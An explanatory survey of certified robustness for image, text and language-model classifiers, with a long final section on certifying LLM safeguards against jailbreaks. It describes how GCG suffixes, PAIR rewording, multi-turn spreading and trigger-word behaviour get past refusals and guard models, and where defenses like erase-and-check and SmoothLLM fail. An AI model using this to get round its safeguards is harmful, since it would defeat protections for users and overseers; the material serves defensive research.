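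Networks also need suitable training before masks work well. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images for two networks, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. When the networks had seen masked images in training, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%. The defended networks' accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The tests used digital patches, not printed ones, and each image needed 666 passes through the network.

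Patch certificates also have gaps, because they assume a limit on the number and size of patches. PatchCURE could not certify any ImageNet-sized image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Patch certificates are also poorly suited to checking each image as it arrives. Zhou and colleagues proved that the earlier masking methods can never certify an image whose patch has already fooled the network. Masking the patch produces the right label, which differs from the network's label for the unmasked image, so the labels cannot all agree, as certification requires.

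MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once. It certified the correct label for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the undefended network, and for 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch. PatchCURE certified none, although it classified more of the attacked pictures correctly. However, MRCert's certified accuracy on clean images was only 39.5% at the larger patch size.

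### Rotations, lighting and natural variation

Rotations and lighting changes alter almost every pixel, so they usually fall far outside an ℓp ball. But each has only one or two parameters, such as an angle or a brightness level, so a certificate can cover a range of those parameters instead.

For brightness, the smoothing theorem applies directly. The classifier adds one random amount to all the pixels instead of separate noise to each. If this amount has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 99% of the copies get the same label, the certified radius is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 59 brightness levels. Ordinary smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 90 to cover the same change on an ImageNet photograph. The calculation ignores that a camera cuts off values above white or below black. Rotation is harder, because turning a picture on a grid of pixels requires estimating new pixel values. Turning it by 10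 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same picture as turning it by 15, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) points out that these certificates apply only to transformations chosen in advance, and proposes learning the relevant changes from data. For each picture, the method finds the 500 most similar ones, measures how these differ from each other, and adds noise mainly in those directions. In a test of detecting whether celebrities were smiling, its certified accuracy was 92% at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

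That comparison makes the new method look better than it should. It used only 100 images, and neither classifier had been trained on noisy images, which ordinary smoothing needs. The 45% stayed the same when the noise doubled, so the network was probably giving every noisy image the same answer. The same σ also represents very different amounts of noise in the two methods.

Like other methods that vary the noise between images, this one has a more basic problem against an attacker. The certificate assumes fixed noise, but an altered image may have different neighbours and therefore different noise. The method may still be useful for measuring how a network responds to natural variation.

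All these results come from benchmark images, so they don't show whether any product relies on a certified classifier. Even the verified ACAS Xu networks were prototypes. Computation is one likely obstacle, and Zargarbashi and colleagues think smoothing often requires too much of it for deployment. Patch defenses require less but are still slow. MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

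## Certificates for text classifiers

An attacker can make every pixel of a picture one level brighter, but can change a word only by replacing it with another. A single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "good" becomes "bad". Networks convert each word into a list of numbers, its *word vector*, and a program could add a little Gaussian noise to that list. But the result would usually match no word, and attackers can only submit text.

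Researchers usually define the threat model for text as a list of allowed edits, such as replacing words with synonyms or mistyping up to three letters. A certificate proves that no combination of these edits changes the classifier's answer. Somebody has to write the list, so it may leave out edits that attackers use or include edits that change the text's meaning. Most experiments use sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is positive or negative.

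### Interval bounds over synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed an attacker to replace every word of a film review at once. Each word had up to eight possible replacements, its nearest neighbours among word vectors that keep opposites apart. A language model then ruled out replacements that made the text much less likely. The median IMDB review still had 10³¹ variants, far too many to test.

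Giving all synonyms the same word vector would make swapping them have no effect, but it would also merge words with very different meanings, because neighbours form chains. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those with their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

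Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP). For each word, the program finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed replacements, then passes these boxes through the network as it would pass pixel ranges through an image classifier. A box also contains many points that correspond to no word, so the bounds can be loose. They therefore added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into small boxes. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews.

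With certified training, the best network, a small convolutional one, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 reviews. An automated search for harmful word replacements reduced its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the proofs covered nearly all the reviews on which the network was robust. An ordinary network of the same design fell to 7.9% under the same attack. In one case, an ordinary network changed its answer when "discovered" replaced "found" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

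That is a much smaller loss than on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. This may be partly because the threat model is mild, since 24,389 words, almost half the vocabulary, had no allowed replacement. The certified network also showed signs of the over-regularization seen in image classifiers. It labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind allowed fewer edits in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), at most three synonym substitutions or three typos per sentence. A box around every word would be far too large, because it would include sentences in which every word had changed. They started from all the sentences that differ from the original in one place, and moved each three times as far from the original in the space of word vectors. Any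 sentence with three edits is then the average of three of these points, so a convex shape that encloses all the points also contains that sentence.

The sentences came from SST, a collection of film reviews, and were short enough for Huang and colleagues to try every combination of up to three typos, as many as 1.4 million per sentence. This makes the comparison of attacks and proofs unusually clean. A network with adversarial training kept 74.9% accuracy under a standard attack but only 25.8% when they tried every combination. The network with certified training kept 73.1% in both tests. The standard attack missed typos such as "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times".

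Certified training's advantage nearly disappeared with synonyms. No sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and certified training kept 76.5% accuracy against all of them, compared with 74.6% for adversarial training. On unaltered sentences, adversarial training was more accurate, at 85.0% compared with 81.7%. Certified training therefore seems most useful when there are too many variants to try. The synonym list also had faults. For example, it allowed "fails loudly in execution" to become "fails aloud in execution".

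Both groups used shallow networks. IBP did not work on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals became too loose to give any result.

### Bounding attention

BERT and most later language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different words in three steps:

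1. For every pair of words, the layer multiplies a list of numbers computed from one word by a list computed from the other, and adds up the products to get a score.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. Each word's new vector is a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the words.

After one such layer, a change to a single word affects every position in the text. Steps 1 and 3 also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, the same difficulty as in image transformers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which encloses each product between two planes. For example, if x and y each lie between −1 and 1, then (x + 1)(y + 1) cannot be negative, so xy ≥ −x − y − 1. This bound is exact when x and y are both −1, but when both are 1, it gives −3, although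 the true product is 1.

These errors build up quickly with depth. Shi and colleagues let an attacker move the vector of one word in a Yelp business review. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for ten reviews. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the classifier's answer.

| Layers | Radius certified by IBP | Radius certified by Shi and colleagues | Nearest harmful word |
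|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest harmful word stayed about the same as the network got deeper, so the sevenfold drop in the certified radius probably comes mostly from looser bounds. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly. A certified radius in this space protects against replacing a word only if the new word's vector lies within that radius.

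Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, enclosed the possible values in more flexible shapes called zonotopes. Their average certified radii were 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. They were also the first to certify transformers on long texts where an attacker can replace every word with a synonym. The instructions for their program, *DeepT*, include a run on a six-layer transformer.

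Later work has tightened the bounds for particular steps. Shi and colleagues had split softmax into simpler functions and bounded each one separately. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounded softmax as a single function of all the scores, which gave radii up to 3.24 times larger in a similar running time. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improved the bounds on products. In the example above, xy ≥ x + y − 1 is also true, and it is exact where the other bound is worst. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so the program searches for the best weights, much as α-CROWN does for slopes.

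At six layers, this method certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than Shi and colleagues' method did, but its search took an average of 16 minutes per SST sentence, compared with 11 seconds for theirs. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with zonotopes, so it is unclear which method is better. Their largest models had six layers, or four for TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, while the smaller of the two original BERT models has twelve. The attacker could change only one word. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage", and their deepest models had no more layers than the one in the instructions for *DeepT*.

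### Smoothing with hidden words

Randomized smoothing doesn't require analysing the attention layers, because it uses only the classifier's answers. SAFER, a method from 2020, randomly replaces each word with one of its listed neighbours instead of adding Gaussian noise. Synonyms share most of their neighbours, so an attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes the random copies of the text very little.

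The chains of neighbours also cause problems for SAFER. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's noise has to connect many unrelated words, and accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% while robustness improved somewhat. The paper's own method adds Gaussian noise to a learned representation of the text. It certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions, about the same share as the small network of Jia and colleagues.

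RanMASK, which Zeng et al. (2023) present in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, uses masking to protect against any word replacement, not just those on a list of synonyms. It makes random copies of the text with most of the words replaced by a blank marker, classifies each copy from the remaining words, and takes a vote over the predictions.

Suppose a text has 50 words and each copy hides 45 of them at random. An attacker alters 3 words. The chance that a copy hides all 3 is

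45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 ≈ 0.724

In the copies that show none of the altered words, the original and altered texts are identical, so the votes are too. The other 27.6% of copies show at least one altered word, and in the worst case all of their votes change. With two classes, the answer is therefore safe if it originally had more than 50% + 27.6% = 77.6% of the votes.

Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 6 altered words, because with 7, more than half of the copies would show at least one. Hiding more words raises this limit:

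| Words visible, out of 50 | Chance that 3 altered words are all hidden | Most altered words a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 14 |
| 5 | 72% | 6 |
| 10 | 50.4% | 3 |
| 20 | 21% | 1 |
| 25 | 12% | 0 |

A classifier that sees 25 of the 50 words can probably judge the text well, but it gets no certificate. With two visible words, it could in principle get a certificate for 14 changed words, but two random words seldom reveal whether a review is favourable. A better language model can guess more from fragments and so come closer to the limit for a given number of visible words, but it cannot exceed that limit, which depends only on the length of the text and how many words are visible.

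Because masking covers every replacement, it also covers those that change the correct answer. A certificate that covers replacing any one word in "a great film" would prove that the classifier also labels "a terrible film" positive. MNIST balls that contain images of other digits have the same problem. Masking therefore makes more sense for long texts, whose meaning depends on many words, than for single sentences.

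Masking also compares texts position by position, so an attacker who adds "Honestly" to the start of a review shifts every later word and changes almost every position. RS-Del avoids this by deleting words instead of masking them, so that the remaining words close up. Its certificates cover *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and the extra "Honestly" counts as one edit. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, the chance that three edited words all disappear is 0.9³, or 72.9%. This is almost the same as in the masking example, and the limit is again six edits, so covering insertions and deletions as well as replacements barely reduces the number of edits certified.

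### Language models as classifiers

Since smoothing needs only answers, it can in principle certify a commercial language model whose weights are secret. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to GPT-3.5, an old model by then, which they used to classify text and solve maths problems. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and discards the least important ones.
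2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text and replaces randomly chosen words in each with similar ones.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the certificate follows from the votes by a calculation like the one above.

The table gives the average number of changed words against which a prediction is certified. SST-2 is a version of SST, AG News contains news articles in four categories, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

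| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Taken at face value, these certificates cover changes to only one to four words. They deserve less trust than ordinary smoothing certificates because all three methods ran on the shortened text, and the radius counts only changes to that text. An attacker changes the full text, and one well-chosen edit might alter which words the language model keeps.

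CluCERT also seems to break an assumption of its own proof. The masking argument requires that a hidden word have no influence on the copy, but Wang and colleagues replace each hidden word with a similar one, so an altered word can still affect the copy through its substitute. The grouping step causes another problem. The proof bounds how far an attack can shift the votes of all the copies, but the certificate uses only the votes of the largest group, and an attack might change which group is largest.

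The results on GSM8K illustrate the problem, because the formal definition of the radius allows any word, including a number, to be replaced with any other. A valid certificate for one word would mean that the answer stays the same when "five apples" becomes "six apples", so it would usually be wrong for the changed question. These certificates either hold only for near-synonyms or prove that the system's answer does not depend on the numbers in the question.

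CluCERT made a model harder to attack in practice, which is useful, but many attacks still succeeded. On SST-2 sentences, the TextBugger attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against Vicuna, an open language model, when CluCERT defended it, compared with 52.3% when RanMASK did.

### Paraphrases

These certificates usually do not cover paraphrases. Jia and colleagues cover replacements but not insertions or deletions, and Huang and colleagues state that their specification does not include paraphrases. The transformer results cover small shifts of a few word vectors, or synonyms in fixed positions.

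Masking and deletion come closer to covering paraphrases because they don't restrict what the new words are. But rewording a quarter of a 50-word text takes at least 12 changes, twice the limit with five visible words. A freer paraphrase may keep none of the original words, as when "The film was dull" becomes "I couldn't stay awake". The edit distance between these two sentences is no smaller than between two unrelated ones, so no certificate based on counting edits can include the paraphrase without also including texts with a different meaning.

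How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who must keep a particular text nearly intact, such as a customer's published review, may be limited to a few edits. A spammer can reword the whole text, which language models now make easy.

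## Certificates for language-model safeguards

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a *guard model*, a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. GCG, the best-known automated jailbreak method, searches for a mostly meaningless string that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request.

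Certificates that cover a limited number of edits fit this attack badly, because the attacker has no reason to keep the change small and can add text longer than the request itself. But unlike the designer of a sentiment classifier, who has to guard against attacks in both directions, the defender only needs to stop harmful prompts from passing as harmless, since nobody attacks a harmless prompt to make it look harmful.

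### Checking the prompt with parts removed

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this asymmetry in a method called erase-and-check. (Aounon Kumar had also led one of the 2020 proofs on the limits of smoothing.) The simplest version protects against text added at the end of a prompt:

1. A filter examines the whole prompt.
2. The program removes the last token (a word or part of a word) and the filter examines what is left. This repeats until the program has removed d tokens.
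3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to a request that the filter flags on its own. If d is at least 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker chose the tokens or how the filter works. The system needs only one flagged version to reject a prompt, while randomized smoothing needs a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues report much better certificates than they got from smoothing.

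If the attacker can add text elsewhere, the program has to try many more removals. These are the numbers of versions for a prompt that is 50 tokens long after the attack:

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 811 |
| Two such blocks | about 200,000 |
| Up to 20 single tokens, anywhere | about 10¹⁴ |

With a small filter based on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, guarding against one block of up to 30 adversarial tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Guarding against scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, so guarding against a single block covered the automated attacks of the time.

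The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without any additions. It was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2, an open language model, as the filter, and 100% on 120 harmful prompts with DistilBERT. The removal step improves on the filter alone. Without it, GCG needed only 12 added tokens to reduce the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100% to zero.

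The proof can't make the filter more accurate. Llama 2 missed 8% of harmful prompts with nothing added to them, so an attacker can try different requests until one works. The 100% result is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter's training prompts came from the same collection as the 120 test prompts.

Each extra version of a harmless prompt that the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm. The DistilBERT filter still passed about 98% of harmless prompts, partly because its training data included shortened ones. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster when the program removed blocks from the middle.

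Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter. "Explain how not to poison a dog" is harmless, but removing "not" makes it harmful. The method has to reject the original request because an attacker could have added the "not".

Kumar and colleagues also tested shortcuts, including checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of GCG's prompts in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it loses the guarantee.

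### Voting over altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG's added text is fragile. Changing about 10% of its characters at random could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defense works as follows:

1. The program makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. The language model answers every copy, and an automated judge labels each answer as harmful or not.
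3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, the program returns one of them. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

The certificate rests on the assumption that the attack is what Robey and colleagues call *k-unstable*, meaning that it works if fewer than k characters of the added text change and fails if k or more do. Under this assumption, the chance that a random copy is harmless can be found by counting, and the chance that the vote is right follows from the binomial distribution.

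For example, the attacked prompts for Llama 2 had an average of 168 characters, 95 of them in the added text. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the added text. With ten copies, the formula gives these results:

| Changes needed to stop the attack (k) | Chance that one copy is harmless | Chance that the defense works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
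| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on k, and nobody knows k for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Randomized smoothing for images covers every attack that moves the input by less than a set distance. SmoothLLM's certificate instead assumes that the attack is fragile, which the attacker can try to change.

In practice, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to the defense, but the adapted version was no stronger. They then tested PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

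The defense runs the model once for each altered copy of the prompt, and the alterations make the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The certificate also depends on the judge's verdicts being correct. Robey and colleagues found that several judges counted a reply as a jailbreak when the model had only complained that the question was a series of unrelated words. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a new automated judge and warns against certifying a model as safe based solely on it or any similar classifier.

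### A guarantee fitted to known attacks

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with single characters changed at random, the rate after k changes was close to

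0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This is about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. The old assumption is too optimistic because it treats an attack as certain to fail after k changes, though Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative.

The replacement assumes that once k characters have changed, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε. In the paper's example, a company accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. According to the paper's formula, ten copies are then enough for a 95% chance that the defense works.

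This guarantee is more realistic than the original certificate, but much weaker than a worst-case one. The curve describes attacks that people have already tried, so it gives only a lower limit on the best possible attack's success, while a certificate needs an upper limit. The PAIR attack already requires a different curve, which declines more slowly and has a higher floor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that users would have to fit the curve again for their own model and threat, so the guarantee can't cover an attack before someone has measured it.

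Averaging causes a second problem. Suppose 5% of attack strings survive any random changes and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is 5%, which satisfies the company's limit. The formula assumes each copy has an independent 5% risk, so it predicts that a vote over more copies will make the defense almost perfect. But the surviving strings succeed however many copies vote, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

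### Hiding tokens at random

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues applied the masking approach from text classification to refusals. Their method makes several copies of the prompt, hides a random share of the user's tokens in each while leaving the developer's instructions intact, and takes a vote across the copies on whether to refuse. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on prompts with missing tokens so that it could recognize a harmful request from fragments.

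GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of the tokens visible. Cheng and colleagues also report that the refusals were certified against an average of 14.6 changed tokens, but this result doesn't follow from their proof.

Let ρ be the chance that a copy hides every changed token. In the worst case, as with RanMASK, all the other copies switch their votes from "refuse" to "comply", so the lead of "refuse" must be greater than 2(1 − ρ). Wang and colleagues use this condition in its basic form. Cheng and colleagues also derive it in their proof, but their theorem as stated requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is too small by 1.

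When 70% of the tokens are visible, only 30% of the copies hide a given token. Certifying even a single changed token is then impossible, because the lead would have to exceed 1.4 and a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1. Cheng and colleagues confirm this with a worst case, a model that behaves normally until it sees a trigger word. One such word would be visible in 70% of the copies and would win the vote.

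Even under the mistaken condition, the 100,000 copies that Cheng and colleagues used could certify at most seven changed tokens at this setting, fewer than the reported average.

The correct condition gives a certificate only if fewer than half of the tokens are visible. With 30% visible, the certificate covers at most one changed token. With 10% visible, it can cover about six, but at that setting the model scored 34% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The theorem covers only replaced tokens, while GCG adds new ones. Training on incomplete prompts may well be a useful defense, but only the experiments support this.

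### Bounding the output of a narrow chatbot

A certificate can also limit what comes out of a system instead of what goes in. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering health questions, that someone tries to use for help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, adds a small *guide model* that has learned only from text on the permitted topic:

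1. The main language model drafts a response to the user's prompt.
2. The guide model calculates how likely it would be to write the same response. It never sees the prompt.
3. If the response is far more likely under the main model than under the guide model, the program discards it and asks for another. After a set number of attempts, it declines to answer.

Suppose the program accepts a response only if the main model's probability of writing it is at most 10¹⁰ times the guide model's. If the guide model gives some off-topic response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the program can accept it only when the main model's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or less. With one attempt per prompt, the system therefore produces that response with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. With T attempts, the bound is T times as large. This holds for *every* prompt, because an attacker can influence the main model but not the guide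 model's probability for a given response. (In VALID, the permitted ratio grows with the length of the response.)

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with Llama 3 as the main model and a guide model with about 1/40 as many parameters. Without a certificate, the system scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. When the bound had to be at most 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in a test collection, the score was 66.7%. At 10⁻¹⁰ it was 47.7%, because the system rejected many correct answers. (These scores combine the main model's multiple-choice answers with a check on whether VALID would accept the correct written answer, so the system didn't have to write the answers itself.)

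The main weakness is that each bound applies to one exact response. If any of a trillion wordings would satisfy an attacker, and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total over all forbidden responses, so they use the largest bound in a finite sample. They suggest that a service with ten requests per second should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic response a year. That calculation works for a single forbidden response but not for a large set.

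A response can also be on topic and still be harmful. The guide model judges only the response, so it would accept "once a year" from a tax chatbot whether the user asked how often to file a tax return or how often to shower. It may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite. VALID is therefore most useful for a chatbot with a narrow subject and of little use for a general assistant, whose permitted topics include almost everything.

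### Certificates for guard models

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to certify guard models directly in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026). Bounding a whole transformer is too hard, so they analysed only its last layer. This layer receives a list of numbers that the model has computed from the prompt, takes a weighted sum of them, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The guard model flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

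Kezins and colleagues collected the lists of numbers for 10,000 toxic prompts and enclosed them in a box. Since the last layer is linear, the lowest score in the box is at a corner, which a simple formula gives. If that score is above the threshold, the guard model flags every point in the box.

The three trained guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, all failed verification. Each had at least one box containing points below the threshold, whether the toxic prompts were enclosed in a single box or several smaller ones. But the verification adds little here. Some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds, so running the models on those prompts would have revealed the failures without a proof.

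A successful proof would not have covered much either. In a trial with 9,900 of the prompts, the single box for Llama 3.1 contained only 23% of the held-out toxic prompts. Because the analysis skips the rest of the network, it also can't determine which real prompts lead to a given point in the box.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. It was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the guard model then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. Some known toxic prompts still scored below the lower threshold, so the 100% is more accurate for the fitted distribution than for the guard model. The percentages also assume that prompts are drawn at random from the fitted distribution, which is not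 how an attacker chooses them.

Kezins and colleagues also discuss the strongest deployed filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are guard models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to block. They write that the safety claims for these filters rest exclusively on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break the system. They grant that the filters have held up well against difficult attacks, but point out that such tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. In 2025 Emde and colleagues similarly wrote that existing safeguards were supported only by tests, and that attackers had got around many of them shortly after release.

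Erase-and-check could in principle add a guarantee to such a filter, since it needs only the filter's outputs. But even to protect against 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt, the filter would have to run up to 21 times on every harmless request. The guarantee would also cover only added tokens, which matter less if attackers can reword their requests.

### Rewording, conversations and images

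Erase-and-check treats a reworded request as a new prompt, so its guarantee applies only if the filter recognizes the new wording on its own. The same is true of a translation, so the guarantee is weaker in languages where the filter works less well. SmoothLLM's assumption is also least plausible for reworded prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say PAIR resists random typos because it works through the meaning of a prompt, which usually survives a few changed characters.

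Long conversations cause a different difficulty, because an attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which is harmful alone. Removing text then can't uncover a harmful original, because no message contained one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite research in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM also don't cover images, since both work by removing or changing text. The pixel certificates for image classifiers wouldn't fill this gap, because they guarantee a constant label, not a harmless written answer.

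Nobody has a formal definition of harm, so these certificates rely on substitutes. Erase-and-check uses a filter's verdict, SmoothLLM uses a judge, and Kezins and colleagues use a sample of toxic prompts. Christiano's proposal to use a model of an overseer as the specification has the same limit, since a proof about a substitute applies to harm only as far as the substitute represents it accurately. CaMeL avoids this problem by controlling what untrusted text can do, but it leaves harmful requests from the user to other safeguards.

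Unlike the other certificates, VALID has a bound that holds for reworded prompts, other languages and conversations of any length, because its guide model never receives the user's input. The same argument would apply to prompts with images, although Emde and colleagues tested only text. VALID can cover all these inputs because it restricts answers by topic rather than by harm, so it offers no protection against harmful answers on the permitted subject.
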